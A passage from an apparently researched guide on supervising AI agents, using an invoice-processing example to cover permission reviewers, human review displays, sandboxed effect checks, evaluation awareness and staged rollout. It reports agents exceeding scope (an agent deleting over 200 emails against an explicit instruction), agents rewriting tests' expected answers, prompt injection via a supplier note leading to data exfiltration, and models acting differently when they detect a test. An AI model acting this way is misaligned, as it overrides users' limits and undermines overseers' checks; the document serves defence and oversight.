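Automatic reviewers do much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software tasks that didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to do. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

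A human reviewer would probably have struggled too, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. Switching to a stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. Adding one statement of the permitted scope cut the miss rates to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that statement in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The bookkeeper may therefore gain more from writing "only March invoices, and only files I added" at the start than from studying each prompt.

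### How well people review finished work

Programmers usually review each other's code through pull requests, which are proposed changes, before adding it to the shared project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited the longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. The odds that code contained a warning sign of a security problem were 37% lower for the agents than for people.

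These figures don't show how many defects reviewers missed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment to measure this. Developers would review either an agent's changes by themselves or the changes together with the original prompt, a short explanation or the full session record. The researchers would then count the defects the developers found.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, have run a related experiment on the last step of a job. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing. Half the requests broke a limit the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

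| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, and people still approved most of the safe requests, so review can work. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain because, with only 20 people per display, the true difference between the last two displays could be anything from a 20-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they might miss more in ordinary work, where such requests are rare.

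In a study cited by Hossain and colleagues, a clearer display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also increased their false confidence.

### When harm looks like part of the task

One of Hossain and colleagues' examples closely resembles the invoice job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is harmful only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

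The fourth display shows the user's original limit and states that the attachment comes from the full rows, but the reviewer still has to notice that the two conflict. This display didn't help when the harm depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged facts.

Even a careful comparison would miss some harmful changes. Suppose a fraudster's invoice gets the agent to replace a supplier's account number in the table. The list of changes shows one altered cell, and when the bookkeeper compares it with the invoice, the numbers match because both came from the fraudster. The bookkeeper has to call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had to expose the change. An agent is no better able to notice, and in YoloFS's tests Claude accepted three destructive changes as normal parts of the job.

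A long list of changes can also hide a rare error. If the bookkeeper opens 30 of the 300 invoices at random and 40 of the 300 are wrong, they have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong invoice. If only three are wrong, the chance is 27%. A random sample is therefore good at finding a mistake the agent makes repeatedly, such as reading pence as pounds. The bookkeeper should check every deletion and new account number, because a single error in these can be expensive.

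### Actual effects and independent tests

A list of changes should come from software that records what happened, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. Reading a command isn't enough to know what it will do, either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program. In a project with a different cleaning rule, the same command also deletes the source code and its saved history.

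Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records the effects. A reviewing model then decides whether to keep or discard them. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. Inside Claude Code, damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode's reviewer and in 6.9% with Caper. In the researchers' own harness, Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, while the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of them without the record of effects. A model made these decisions, so the test doesn't show how well people would use the same information.

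In one task, a database update also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command. A preview of changes to a live ledger can reveal the same kind of problem. Software can compare the proposed entries with the real ledger and list the new entries, their total and every existing record that would change or disappear. It should use the real ledger rather than the test copy, because a colleague may have posted some of the same invoices since the firm made the copy. The bookkeeper's approval should cover only the version they saw. Hossain and colleagues' design requires another check if the details of an action change after review.

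Tests help only if the agent can't shape them to fit its work. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that changed a test's expected answer instead of fixing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, finds that tests written by AI can run and pass while catching fewer real faults than tests written by people.

An agent that writes both the work and the test can also make the same mistake in both. If it reads pence as pounds and then checks the ledger against its own table, the test will pass. Comparing the ledger with the suppliers' monthly statements would reveal the error. The bookkeeper should keep this second test outside the working folder and run it without the agent.

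### A release step the agent can't take

An agent that can release its own work can skip all of these checks. Firms have long reduced fraud and error by having one person prepare a payment and another authorise it. The invoice job can follow the same rule if the agent prepares a file of entries and only the bookkeeper has the credential to load it into the real accounts. Auto mode blocks production releases by default, but this protection is weaker because the reviewing model may misclassify a release as approved by the user.

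Wu and colleagues' tests also show why the agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. They compared Caper, which has a separate reviewer, with YoloFS, which relies on the agent to undo its mistakes before the user's final review. With YoloFS, the agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and damage remained in 35.3% of the 102. With Caper, damage remained in 7.8% in the researchers' own harness. A user might have caught some of the remaining damage in YoloFS's final review.

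The person who releases the work can get tired too. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. If their colleagues spend the same total time on review, each pull request gets 20% less review time. A firm can avoid this by limiting how much work an agent submits at once, or by using some of the time it saves on prompts to review the results.

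## What success in testing says about production, and how access is widened

Suppose the agent has entered 300 invoices in the test ledger, and the bookkeeper has checked each against the original and found no mistakes. The firm now has to decide whether that record is good enough to give the agent access to the real accounts.

### What 300 clean runs prove

The 3/*n* rule comes from a short calculation. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of invoices, the chance that it gets $n$ independent invoices right is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

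$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 invoices, the limit is about 1%. An agent with that failure rate would have a one-in-20 chance of passing the test, and it would get about 100 of the next 10,000 live invoices wrong.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. An agent that corrupts the ledger in one batch out of 1,000 would complete 300 batches without an accident about 74% of the time.

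One mistake in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the firm then rewrites the agent's instructions to fix the mistake, it has a different agent, and the count restarts from zero. The same applies when the supplier replaces the model.

The calculation assumes that the bookkeeper notices every mistake. If they notice only a share $c$, the limit becomes $3/(cn)$, so a bookkeeper who notices half the mistakes can rule out only rates above 2%.

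It also assumes that the runs are independent. The 300 invoices might come from only 20 suppliers, each with its own layout. If the agent reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the test amounts to 20 independent trials instead of 300, and the agent could still misread up to 14% of other suppliers' layouts.

Finally, the limit applies only to invoices like those in the test. If a share $s$ of live invoices is of a kind that the test left out, the agent might fail on all of them:

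$$p_{\text{live}} \le (1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s$$

If $s$ is 2%, the limit rises from 1% to about 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000. Testing more invoices of the same kind lowers only the original 1%.

### How live work differs from the test

The email agent accident that Yan cites happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox that held little of value. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

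The story comes from Yue's own posts, one of which Fortune (2026) quotes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists only an attempt to delete them. Yue had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, so the main facts are probably right.

Yue thought the size of the real inbox might explain the failure. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long session. The condensed version may have left out the instruction to wait, as happened in some of the cases Zhong and colleagues studied. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" could also have caused the failure. Yue had removed every one she could find in the agent's files, but she didn't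 know whether she had missed any.

If compaction was the cause, more weeks of testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because no session there was long enough to trigger compaction. A test on a few thousand copied messages might have revealed it. The bookkeeper can run a similar test by giving the agent a year of invoices in one session and checking whether it still follows the first instruction at the end.

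Live data is also messier than test data. Suppliers send photographs, handwritten corrections and two invoices in one file, and the bookkeeper won't think to include every such case in the test.

The 3/*n* rule does not apply to fraud, because it assumes that invoices arrive more or less at random, while a fraudster searches for the one wording that works. A clean record on ordinary invoices therefore doesn't show how the agent will handle a hostile one, and the firm needs separate tests using invoices with planted instructions.

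The agent works alone in the test ledger but shares the real one with colleagues. A colleague may post an invoice after the agent checks that it is missing but before the agent enters it, so the invoice is recorded twice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend varying such conditions in tests, including the timing and whether other agents are present.

In live use, an agent's mistakes also affect its later work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which causes later steps to order too much or too little. Errors can't build up this way in a test that resets the ledger after every batch. Running several months of invoices through the same test ledger would be better, because the agent would have to work with its own earlier entries.

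### Whether models behave differently in tests

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and act differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of earlier sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, and its score for the record was the share of answers that pointed to a test. In a random pair of one test and one real session, the models scored the test higher 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outperformed that company's older ones, so current models are probably better at this.

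These results show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether the answer changes their behaviour. Some of the scores also reflected style. About 11% of the variation in scores for real sessions depended on which model produced the session.

How often a model recognizes that it is being tested depends heavily on the kind of test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with users and replaces the old model's last reply with one written by a new model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of live conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of conversations replayed this way and almost 100% of standard tests.

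The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but such a difference need not change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined behaviour in depth in only one model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings.

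Other experiments found large effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a task in which models' own values biased their answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

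A model's behavior can also depend on what it thinks a test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated them in its reasoning as a test of ability rather than safety. A model can also behave worse in a test. In Anthropic's replications of its security incidents, newer Claude models did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

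Much of this research concerns safety tests and value-laden questions, where a model has some reason to act differently when observed. It has hardly any such reason when entering invoices, so a small firm probably doesn't need to worry that its agent is only pretending to be competent. A more plausible problem is that the agent is less cautious in tests. If it concludes that the ledger is fake, it may delete apparent duplicates more freely than it would in real accounts, or may not query an odd amount from a supplier that obviously doesn't exist.

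The firm can reduce this problem by replaying its own past work, much as OpenAI does. Last quarter's invoices are real, and the firm already knows the correct entries for them. The bookkeeper should give the agent the same instructions as in live use and keep words such as "test" out of file names.

OpenAI also tested how well a replay predicts live use by estimating the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and comparing them with the rates after release. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but the worst were out by a factor of about 10. Even with about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A firm with 300 old invoices should expect much rougher estimates. Recent data gave better predictions, which is a reason to replay last quarter's invoices before older ones.

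Repeating an agent's old actions on live systems could be dangerous, so OpenAI had a second model imitate the responses of files and outside services. When that model had access to the project's files and records of earlier responses, another model could hardly distinguish its imitations from real responses. The firm's test ledger has the same purpose and is much simpler to build.

### What the official guidance recommends

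In their joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. By that standard, giving an agent access to even a folder of suppliers' bank details is questionable. The agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and giving agents no write access to logs. They also want organisations to evaluate an agent at several levels of autonomy, since one that behaves well when a person approves each step may not behave well alone.

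The guide recommends that organisations keep evaluating the agent as they widen its access, and withdraw access after failures. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guide's examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the matter to a person.

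Singapore's framework gives businesses similar guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced the framework in January, and a revised version of the framework followed in May. IMDA asks firms to weigh how likely a failure is against how much harm it could do, considering whether the agent can write or only read, and whether its actions can be reversed. It says firms should test before release whether the agent completes its tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They should then roll it out gradually while monitoring it, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

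IMDA also applied the framework to OpenClaw, the agent that Yue used. It advises firms to enforce approvals in the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule written in a prompt. Before release, someone should try forbidden actions to confirm that the system blocks them. A tester could have asked Yue's agent on the first day to delete a message without approval, and the agent would have failed the test if the deletion had gone through.

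One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company turned this advice into rules. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT help desk system with an agent. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The result was three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
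|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes | Nothing |

The top row is less safe than it looks. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but an impostor who gets the agent to reset an account's password can copy its files long before the next audit.

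Neither the joint guide nor the Dayos case study gives a measurable threshold for moving an agent forward. The guide doesn't set a required number of clean runs, a maximum failure rate or a minimum time at each phase. Dayos's percentages are shares of requests, and the case study doesn't report the scores that separate the tiers.

Singapore has since published more detailed help with testing. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) reports that a starter kit released in October checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the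 government was also reviewing its frameworks in October to cover more autonomous agents.

### How much testing an action needs

A single threshold for every agent would make little sense, because a wrong tax code costs far less than a payment to a fraudster. But a firm can work out its own. Let $B$ be the loss from errors that it will accept in a month, $L$ the cost of one failure, and $N$ the number of invoices a month. The highest failure rate it can tolerate is $B/(LN)$, and by the 3/*n* rule, the number of clean runs needed to support that rate is

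$$n \ge \frac{3LN}{B}$$

Suppose the firm handles 300 invoices a month and will accept £100 of losses a month. If a wrong entry costs £20 to correct, it needs 180 clean runs, which is less than a month's work. If a wrong payment costs £5,000, it needs 45,000 clean runs, which would take twelve and a half years.

Testing can therefore justify letting an agent take actions where a mistake would do little damage, but at a small firm it can't justify actions where a mistake would do serious damage. For those, the firm has to make the mistake impossible, limit the damage or leave the action to a person.

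### Taking the invoice agent into live use

The steps below suit a firm with 300 invoices a month. The figures are invented. A serious mistake means a wrong supplier, a wrong account number, or an amount that is off by more than £50.

| Step | What the agent can do | When the firm moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Test ledger | Enter last quarter's invoices in a test copy | 300 invoices in a row with no serious mistake |
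| Running alongside | Process new invoices at the same time as the bookkeeper, with no effect on the accounts | 600 invoices, including a quarter-end, with no serious mistakes and at most six minor ones |
| Read-only access | Look up suppliers and past entries in the real ledger | One month in which every duplicate it reports is real and the log shows no unrelated searches |
| A small share | Draft entries for invoices under £500 from known suppliers | 300 drafts with no serious mistakes and at most three minor ones |
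| Reversible actions | Post those entries itself, without deleting anything or changing supplier details | Three months in which the ledger agrees with suppliers' statements, and one successful practice at reversing a day's entries |
| Wider use within limits | Post other invoices, up to £2,000 a day in total | The firm keeps payments with the bookkeeper |

In what engineers often call shadow mode, the agent processes new invoices alongside the bookkeeper, whose entries remain the only real ones. Whenever the two disagree, the bookkeeper checks the invoice, because the agent will sometimes be right. This doubles the work for two months. It also doesn't test how suppliers or colleagues would react to the agent's entries, since only the bookkeeper sees them.

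Read-only access lets the agent check for duplicates in the real ledger. The firm should use a credential that doesn't allow writes and keep the agent's network access closed, because the agent could still leak what it reads.

Giving an agent only a small share of live work limits the harm from anything the earlier steps missed. A large company could give it 1% of 100,000 monthly invoices and have 1,000 results within a month. For the small firm, 1% is three invoices a month, and even 5% would take 20 months to produce 300 results. Choosing invoices by value makes more sense there. If about 100 a month are under £500 and from known suppliers, the agent would produce 300 drafts in three months.

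These are also the easiest invoices, so a clean record on them doesn't show that the agent can handle a £4,000 invoice from a new supplier in another currency. When the firm adds harder invoices, those should start as drafts again.

**Reversible actions**, such as posting accounting entries, come next because an accountant can cancel a wrong entry with a correcting one. That is no longer enough once the bookkeeper has paid a supplier based on the wrong entry, so the bookkeeper should check new entries against the invoices before each payment run.

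Limits cap the damage an agent can do between checks. If the agent can post at most £2,000 a day and the bookkeeper reviews its entries every five working days, no more than £10,000 of wrong entries can build up. The accounts system has to enforce the limit, and it has to apply to the daily total, because a hijacked agent could split a large invoice into small ones. Limits on deletion work the same way. If Yue's email service had allowed the agent only 20 deletions a day, she would have kept most of the 200 messages.

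An automatic stop should suspend the agent's credential from outside when the agent does something clearly wrong, such as trying to delete an entry or change an account number, or when ordinary mistakes become more frequent. If the bookkeeper normally corrects 1% of entries, or about three a month, a rule that stops the agent at eight corrections in a month would give a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the rule would stop the agent within the month about 98% of the time. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but interrupt the work more often.

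After a stop, the bookkeeper reverses the wrong entries, and the agent goes back to drafting until someone has found the cause. The joint guide also recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. A small firm that rents its agent may not have this option if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. It can at least save its 300 test invoices with their correct entries and rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.
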